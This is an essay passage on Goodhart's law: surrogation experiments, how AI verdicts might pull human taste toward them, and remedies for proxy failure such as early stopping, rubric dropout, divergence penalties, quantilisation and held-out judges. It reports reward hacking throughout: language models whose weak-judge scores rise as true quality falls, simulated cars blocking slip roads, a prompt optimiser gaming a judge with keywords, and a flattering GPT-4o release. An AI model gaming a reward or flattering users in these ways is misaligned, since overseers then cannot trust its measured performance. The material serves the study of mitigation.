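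Surrogation is a mistake about what a number shows, whereas value capture changes what people want. Managers who surrogate may still want satisfied customers, so evidence that customers lie in the survey would give them a reason to change course. Managers who had come to want a high score for its own sake would have no such reason. Application capture is close to surrogation, since the academic who judges articles by citations hasn't knowingly given up on truth. Proxy failure can occur without a mistake about the measure or a change in what people want. An owner who understands a beauty score perfectly and cares only about beauty can still ruin the front page by letting a program maximise the score.

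Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested how pay affects surrogation. Eighty online workers each played the general manager of a city's water treatment plant, where the aim was to cut costs by changing the chemicals. They chose from nine alternatives, all of which kept water quality within the acceptable range but had possible drawbacks, and were warned that poorer water could seriously affect the very young, the very old and the ill. Half received a fixed bonus worth $5, and the other half received 20 per cent of the plant's savings, converted from an experimental currency. Akinyele measured surrogation by the number of the chosen alternative, with higher numbers indicating more surrogation.

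The average choice was 4.56 on fixed pay and 6.98 on performance pay, a gap of about one standard deviation. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid about saving money and the other half that it was flexible. The first group averaged 6.03 and the second 5.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The effect of pay was large, but it may not be surrogation. A participant on performance pay could know that savings aren't the same as a well-run plant and still choose the option with the bigger bonus. To distinguish surrogation from pursuit of the bonus, researchers have to remove the payment or ask people what they believe. *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, reports that having a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay didn't depend on it. Earlier research found that people paid on an imperfect measure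 come to think it reflects reality better than it does. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, found that they do this less when they can explain their decisions in writing, even if nobody can verify the explanation.

People seem to surrogate partly because it saves effort. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports brain scans of people thinking about measures and the goals behind them. Those who took longer and showed more brain activity surrogated less. This is only a correlation, but it fits the finding that a measure can mislead people who have nothing to gain from it.

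### How a model could seem to improve without changing

Prewitt thinks that saving effort could make AI systems look much better at judging art and morality than they are. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train a model to predict people's verdicts, and measure its accuracy by how often it matches them.
2. Judging what is good or beautiful takes energy and attention, so as the predictions improve, more people let the model judge for them.
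3. The verdicts of these people move towards the model's output.
4. The model matches people's verdicts more often, so its measured accuracy rises, although its judgement is no better.

Suppose people judge whether each of 200 photographs is beautiful, and a model's answers match 140 of their verdicts, or 70 per cent. After seeing the model's answers, people change 30 of the 60 verdicts that differed. The model's answers now match 170 verdicts, so its measured accuracy has risen to 85 per cent even though the model has not changed.

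Whether people have become better or worse judges depends on how often the model was right when it disagreed with them. If each photograph either is or isn't beautiful, and people are equally likely to defer whether the model is right or wrong, the results are:

| Disagreements in which the model was right | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts made wrong | Net change in right verdicts | Measured accuracy |
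|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 of 60 | 20 | 10 | +10 | 85% |
| 30 of 60 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 85% |
| 20 of 60 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 85% |

The measured accuracy is 85 per cent whether people have learned something, gained nothing or become worse judges. A developer who had kept the original verdicts could test the model against them again and get 70 per cent, which would show that the people had changed and the model hadn't. The result wouldn't show which row of the table was true, because art and morality have no independent test of judgement like a chess match.

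If half of the remaining dissenters defer each time, measured accuracy rises to 92.5 per cent and then to about 96, in smaller and smaller steps. Prewitt expects a more sudden rise, because people defer more as the predictions get better. If the share of dissenters who defer equals the model's latest accuracy, 70 per cent becomes 91 and then 99.2. If enough people keep judging for themselves instead, Prewitt expects accuracy to level off near human performance. Prewitt would call that a victory for the culture, though some people would see it as a failure of the technology.

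### Whether people's taste is moving towards AI

The convergence argument is a prediction, and Prewitt offers no measurements of people changing their verdicts. The law school rankings show that a public number can change what people look for, but they come from a magazine, while the argument is about a model that predicts people's own verdicts.

Some evidence suggests that people would resist. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses a test in which 11,123 people made 542,208 judgements about whether pictures were by humans or AI. The 50 pictures consisted of 24 well-regarded human works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations, and 26 made with image generators. The paper also reports that people liked pictures less as they became more inclined to believe that AI had made them.

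This may mean that suspicion of AI lowers liking, but the paper proposes that people also reason in the other direction, and take being moved by a picture as a sign that a human made it. If so, people who loved an AI picture would credit it to a person, and their dislike of AI art would do little to protect their taste, because it wouldn't apply to the AI pictures they liked best. Someone can also dislike pictures made by AI and still trust an AI program's opinion of a photograph, which is the kind of deference that matters for Prewitt's argument.

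In a more direct test, researchers would ask people to judge some photographs, show them scores and ask them to judge the photographs again. They could raise or lower some of the scores at random to measure how far people's judgments followed a change that had nothing to do with the picture. They would also need to ask for judgments again months later, without showing the scores, to find out whether people's taste had changed or they had only gone along with the scores at the time.

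### Learning from critics and teachers

People's judgements also move towards those of good teachers, and usually nobody minds. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what is thrilling about live improvisation in jazz. Nguyen thinks the friend would have been disappointed if the two of them had still valued exactly the same things in jazz ten years later. Nguyen started with the friend's taste and then developed a different one through listening.

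Prewitt accepts that people rightly influence one another's judgements, but thinks it is dangerous to let AI do so. One reason given is the lack of a yardstick, but this can't explain the difference because human critics lack one too. The other is that society depends on people standing behind their own values, and that handing a decision about marriage or a friend in distress to a machine abdicates that responsibility. Prewitt does accept asking a machine to help explore such a decision. This line is reasonable, but it would also rule out doing whatever a priest or an older brother says, so it is an objection to deference in general more than to AI.

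A widely used model reaches more people than a human critic does. Its mistakes would all push in the same direction, like those of a moralometer that every employer used, and there would be fewer independent verdicts to check it against.

### What strangers need numbers for

Simple public measures also do things that rich private values can't. Grades let a student move between schools whose teachers have never met. Before the law school rankings, applicants learned about schools partly by visiting them and talking to people, which was presumably easier for those with money and contacts. Outsiders can use a published number to challenge an institution's account of itself. Even Jerry Muller, the historian known for attacking the "tyranny of metrics", objects only to excessive and inappropriate measurement, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*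 points out.

Pursuing a rating can also improve what the rating measures. Siscoe, who opposes moral scores, thinks restaurants chasing better reviews probably pay more attention to their customers. A government obsessed with its rank on the Human Development Index may still do its citizens good, since the index includes life expectancy and schooling.

Nguyen accepts that cutting carbon emissions and vaccinating a population require clear targets that strangers can share, and that the gains may be worth the loss of nuance. People still lose nuance when they write the targets together. When humanities departments at Nguyen's university united against budget cuts, they agreed to push for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked more creative work from new staff, but the group had no measure of creativity that a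 changing set of representatives could track for years. When jointly made targets like these come to dominate people's own reasoning, Nguyen calls it *value swamping*.

The proposed remedy is *value federalism*, by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. People would pursue some values through large shared targets and settle others in small groups or alone. On this view, the case for public measures is much weaker for beauty than for conduct, because strangers rarely need to agree about which photographs are beautiful but need some common standards for judging officials and employers. The harder problem is stopping people from treating a shared target as the value itself. The Human Development Index came with a detailed report intended to prevent this, but governments still paid attention to the ranking.

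### Telling learning from capture

People may come to agree more with a teacher or a model whether they are learning or being captured, so agreement alone can't show which is happening. Their later verdicts are more informative. On Nguyen's account, people who have learned something go on to adapt it, so their verdicts should eventually differ from their teacher's and from one another's. Hume expected even excellent critics to prefer different poets at different ages. If everyone who used a beauty score came to rank photographs in the same order and kept doing so, that would be a reason to suspect capture. This test doesn't apply to arithmetic, where good pupils all converge on the same answers.

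Taking the score away would also help show whether viewers have learned from a model or are only deferring to it. Those who have learned should be able to judge new pictures without the score and point out what they see in them. They should sometimes reject a false score, though perhaps not always, because it is reasonable to trust a good model up to a point. Viewers who follow false scores as readily as true ones are deferring.

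Having a say in the measure may also matter. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* found that managers surrogated less when they had helped select the strategy, but that deliberating about it without selecting it did not reliably help. This is evidence about mistaking a measure for a goal, not about losing the goal. Nguyen also denies that consent alone prevents capture. People who choose to wear a Fitbit don't control what it counts, just as people who agree to a software licence have no say in its terms.

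None of these checks shows whether the new taste is better than the old one. People judge poorly what they have not yet learned to hear in jazz, or what they stopped noticing as they came to love a high score. Someone who has lived with both tastes can compare them, as Nguyen did with two ways of climbing, but only if they try the alternative while they still remember why anyone would want it.

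## How to use a proxy without driving it to failure

Suppose the photography site hires an editor to choose 100 pictures a month for the front page from 10,000 submissions. The editor wants beautiful pictures but can't look at all 10,000, so relies partly on the beauty score. Researchers have proposed several ways to get the benefit of such a score without the damage, and nearly all require the editor to know something the score doesn't show.

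### Specifying the right variable

One proposal is to measure what one wants. If a car dealer pays staff for each car sold and they start selling at a loss, the dealer left profit out of the measure and can add it. On this view, people who blame Goodhart's law are using a word such as "good" or "beautiful" to cover several expectations they haven't stated. They should imagine how the result could disappoint them and add a variable to prevent each disappointment.

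This is good advice when someone can measure the missing variable, as the dealer can measure profit. An editor who notices that the top pictures are all sunsets can add marks for variety. But some variables can only be estimated with another proxy. A company that hired professional tasters to measure taste might end up with food that suits tasters better than customers. If the editor adds "would still please someone after a year on the wall", somebody has to predict that from today's picture, and the prediction will have its own errors. People also tend to discover a missing variable only after something has gone wrong, as when researchers added a penalty for malformed objects to an image generator's reward.

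Decision theory seems to offer a way to avoid listing variables. Its theorems show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising some utility function, even if they never write one down. One axiom is transitivity, which requires an editor who prefers the harbour to the sunset, and the sunset to the portrait, to prefer the harbour to the portrait.

Neth objects that this gives very little guidance, because the theorems don't restrict what the function values. An editor who ranks pictures only by saturation is consistent, and an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone. Adding that the system should learn people's preferences doesn't help much, because under the theorems' assumptions this is equivalent to learning their utility functions, which is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

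### Stopping when things get worse

The editor could instead rely on the score only until the pictures start getting worse. Neth thinks this is a plausible remedy, because the editor needs to know only whether the pictures are improving, not by how much. It can limit the damage from any mechanism that works gradually, including extremal errors and the neglect of unmentioned features. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the pictures may get worse from the start.

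Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* why it can help to stop training early. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a weaker model as a judge to score each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge not used in training graded answers to a separate set of questions. For one model trained on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

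The proxy score alone does not show when to stop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the true value may already have started to fall by the time the proxy levels off. Independent checks are therefore needed, and they have to be frequent. In tests on a generated workload of training jobs, *EvalStop* (2026) saved 24 per cent of the planned computation by checking after every 5 per cent of training, but less than 1 per cent by checking after every 30 per cent.

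A cruder way to stop early is to consider fewer candidates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which choosing the best of more than 16 answers made the results worse. The preference labels in that experiment had 25 per cent noise, which is about the rate at which real raters disagree.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues devised a stopping rule that needs no judge, provided the designer knows how far the proxy could be from the target. They treat the proxy and the target as directions in a space of possible behaviour. A small change improves the target if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the target's. If the proxy is at most 30 degrees from the target, any small change less than 60 degrees from the proxy therefore improves the target. Optimisation starts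 in roughly the proxy's direction but turns when it meets limits on what is possible, and the designer stops it before its direction is 60 degrees from the proxy's.

A designer who overestimates the angle will stop too soon and lose some of the benefit. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 per cent of their experiments in small artificial environments, so stopping early would often have been unnecessary. Nobody knows the angle for beauty, so the editor would have to rely on a judge.

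### Changing the proxy

Another remedy is to replace the proxy before it does much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, replacing it repeatedly can lead to the best outcome. Each proxy should include both the feature that would add the most to the true value per unit of resources and the feature that would add the least.

Suppose an editor scores photographs for the front page, and photographers spend their time on whatever raises their score. One photographer has ten hours to divide between colour, composition and finding a subject. All three matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. The photographer now spends six hours on colour, three on composition and one on the subject, for a total quality of 5.18. Extra time would do most for the subject and least for colour, so the editor scores only those two and asks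 photographers not to change the time they spend on composition. The photographer moves to 3.5 hours each on colour and subject, and the total rises to 5.47. Extra time would now do most for composition, so the editor scores it with one of the others. Repeating this process brings the total towards its maximum of 5.48.

The conditions are hard to meet. Neth points out that the editor must be able to measure every feature, since the score may have to include any of them, and must know how much each contributes to the true value. The unscored features must also stay constant. An editor who could arrange all this would have little need for a proxy. The proof also relies on Compactness, which Neth finds implausible.

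*Rubric Dropout* takes a much easier approach, which is to change the proxy at random. At each training step, Yang and colleagues ignored a random share of the criteria and scored every answer to a question on the rest. A trick that satisfied one criterion therefore no longer earned a reward every time. This addresses causal and adversarial failures that depend on a fixed rule. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model:

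| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The peaks are close together, so dropping criteria would have added little for a developer who stopped at the right moment. Dropping them mainly protects developers who stop too late, and only partly. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak by step 600.

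The editor could likewise use a random half of the site's criteria each month without announcing which. Near-duplicates would weaken the effect. If "vivid colour" and "rich tones" are each left out independently half the time, both are missing only a quarter of the time, so it is better to drop them together. And if none of the criteria cover the subject of the picture, choosing among them at random won't correct that.

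### Combining several scores

Averaging several scores reduces regressional error if their mistakes differ. Suppose each score equals a picture's beauty plus an error of equal variance, and the correlation between any two scores' errors is ρ. The error in the average of *m* scores then has a variance of

(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *m*

times that of a single score. With one score, a picture's expected beauty is half its score, measured from the average. With four scores whose errors are unrelated, it is 80 per cent of the average score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is only 59 per cent, and even a thousand such scores would not get it above 62.5 per cent. Predictors trained on similar ratings may well have errors this closely related.

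In experiments, combining scores has helped but has not solved the problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ba and colleagues found that the share of people's choices predicted by four image scores ranged from 60 per cent for CLIP to 88 per cent for the best. They therefore used another model to detect early signs that a weak score was spoiling the pictures, then dropped that score and went back to an earlier version of the generator. Because an average can hide losses on individual scores, they also counted how many pictures beat the baseline on all four. Their method did better than its rivals, but only 17 per cent of its pictures met this standard.

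*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes using a small set of trustworthy judgements to help decide how much weight each score deserves. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated robots in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Each robot considered up to 75 possible movements and used a deliberately faulty simulator to score their safety and progress. In one group of tasks where the faults had done much harm, new weights raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across 57 tasks with the same kind of fault, the safe completion rate rose only from 52.3 to 53.9 per cent, and with another kind of fault it fell.

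Neth adds that even a set of proxies can omit something nobody can measure. If all the editor's scores are computed from the image file, none is likely to show that a touching picture was staged.

### Staying close to ordinary pictures

A penalty for leaving the range in which people have seen the proxy work should help to prevent extremal failures. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from ordinary behaviour, such as the way people usually drive or, for the editor, choosing submissions at random. It defines a proxy as something that correlates with the target within that behaviour, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a worse result than the ordinary behaviour did.

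They prove that the improvement in the target is at least

(1/*r*) × [gain in the proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Here *r* is the correlation in ordinary behaviour, and both gains are in standard deviations. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures the departure from ordinary behaviour. To calculate it, take how many times likelier each chosen picture has become than under a random choice, average this over the choices and subtract 1. If the editor chooses at random from the top tenth, each of those pictures becomes ten times as likely, so χ² is 9. If the scores follow a bell curve, the guaranteed improvement in beauty is:

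| Editor chooses at random from | χ² | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top half | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Top fifth | 4 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 0.50 | None |
| Top hundredth | 99 | None | None |

These are worst cases. If beauty and the score jointly followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.8, the top-scoring tenth of pictures would average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean in beauty. But the editor doesn't know how beauty relates to the score among the highest-scoring pictures, and the table shows how quickly a good correlation among ordinary pictures stops being enough. To estimate that correlation, the editor needs people to judge the beauty of some pictures without using the score.

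In simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues compared training with and without penalties in five settings. In one, self-driving cars earned rewards for high average speeds. They blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move freely, while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380, but with the best penalty it rose to −1,150. For a language model, the true reward, as measured by a larger reward model, fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with a χ² penalty.

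The best penalty improved the true reward in all five settings. However, Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward, and the editor can't observe the true reward. Their theorem suggests a strength based on the correlation, but the experiments mainly show that a good strength exists.

The type of penalty matters too. Developers usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rises slowly when an option becomes far more likely than before. Making a picture 100 times as likely contributes about 4.6 to this divergence but 99 to the χ² divergence. Developers also usually compare individual actions, which can miss a large change in what those actions lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a program gave only slightly less insulin than usual at each step, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.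 An editor could make the same mistake by checking only that each month's pictures are slightly more vivid than the last month's. It would be safer to compare them with the pictures people submitted before the site introduced the score.

Staying close to the ordinary has worked when optimising aesthetic scores. Hwang and colleagues, for example, penalised unusual noise, but they concede that a low penalty doesn't guarantee ordinary noise, so the penalty is itself a proxy. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) reports that when an image generator was trained on an aesthetic score, other scores held up until the aesthetic score reached about 7, then declined slightly.

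But such a penalty counts against good surprises as well as bad ones. The picture of the harbour in fog is beautiful partly because hardly any other submission looks like it.

### Choosing at random from the top tenth

*Quantilisation* directly limits how far choices can depart from ordinary ones. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the idea. A quantiliser ranks the options in a trusted collection by score and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*, rather than always taking the highest-scoring option. It is therefore at most 1/*q* times as likely to choose any given option as a random draw from the whole collection would be. The expected hidden harm is each option's probability multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over all the options, so it too is at most 1/*q* times that of a random draw.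 This limit is 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth.

Suppose ten of the ten thousand submissions are stolen, and publishing one costs the site $50,000. If the editor chose 100 pictures at random, the front page would contain 0.1 stolen pictures on average, for an expected cost of $5,000. In the worst case, all ten stolen pictures are among the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the editor chose 100 of those 1,000 at random, one would be stolen on average, and the expected cost would be $50,000, ten times as much. An editor who took the top 100 could publish all ten and lose $500,000. Choosing at random from the top 1,000 limits the expected cost of any hidden harm to ten times what it would be with a fully random choice, even if nobody has thought of that harm.

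Choosing from the top 1,000 instead of the top 100 is safer but lowers the average score. If scores follow a bell curve, the average falls from 2.67 standard deviations above the mean to 1.75. If the score is accurate, the editor gives up some beauty for no benefit.

The guarantee covers harms that the score misses, but a score can also miss benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee can fail if those benefits are unlimited. Ordinary pictures might then be acceptable on average only because large benefits make up for large harms, and the top-scoring tenth could contain the harms without the benefits.

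Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the trusted collection. On all three, the quantilisers did better than programs that maximised the proxy. But a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only on the task with a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

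The choice of collection matters a great deal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, but also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If photographers learn to oversaturate their pictures, bad pictures can fill the top-scoring tenth. MIRI warns that quantilisers also do badly in repeated games. If harm requires three rare choices in a row, and each becomes ten times as likely, the harm can become 1,000 times as likely.

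Khattar and colleagues tested a related method that chose among 75 movements at random, with higher-scoring movements more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the highest score. The best settings raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent under one kind of simulator fault and from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent under another. However, they picked those settings after seeing the results, and with 600 attempts per setting, gaps of this size could be due to chance. Choosing too randomly lost most of the benefit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends improving the reward as well as limiting optimisation in such ways, because weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable score.

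### Keeping a judge outside the loop

Some errors cannot be detected from the score alone. In part of the robot experiment, Khattar and colleagues rejected every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The robots still chose an unsafe movement 95 times when they considered five candidates and 161 times when they considered 75. The simulator had wrongly predicted that these movements were safe, and a larger search found more of them.

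The editor therefore needs a held-out measure, such as a panel of practised viewers who live with the pictures for a while and never see the scores. The panel's results will be noisy if it judges only a few pictures. If it calls 70 of 100 pictures beautiful one month and 60 of 100 the next, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. With 400 pictures each month, the same percentage gap would occur by chance about one time in 300.

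Even a real drop may have another cause. Neth points out that the effects of optimisation can be delayed and that unrelated events can also make things worse. The editor could tell some of the possible causes apart by mixing in pictures chosen at random from the month's submissions and some old ones the panel has already judged. If ratings of the old pictures fall too, the panel has probably changed. If only the new pictures get lower ratings, including those chosen at random, the submissions have become worse, perhaps because photographers are working for the score. A drop only in the selected pictures suggests that the selection is the cause.

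A judge also stops being independent if people keep adjusting things to satisfy it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that used a model's judgements to improve its prompts. The judge gave weight to certain keywords, so the program came to begin every explanation with a standard opening full of them. The researchers had tuned a judge until it agreed exactly with human labels 80 per cent of the time on 15 software projects, but on the full set of 54 it agreed only 51.9 per cent of the time. If the editor revised the score every month until the panel approved, the panel's approval would become a target too. Keeping a second panel in reserve and consulting it rarely would slow this down.

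The judges should also be free to describe problems that nobody asked about, as some testers did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI released it anyway, so an outside judge is of little use unless someone is prepared to stop when the judge objects.
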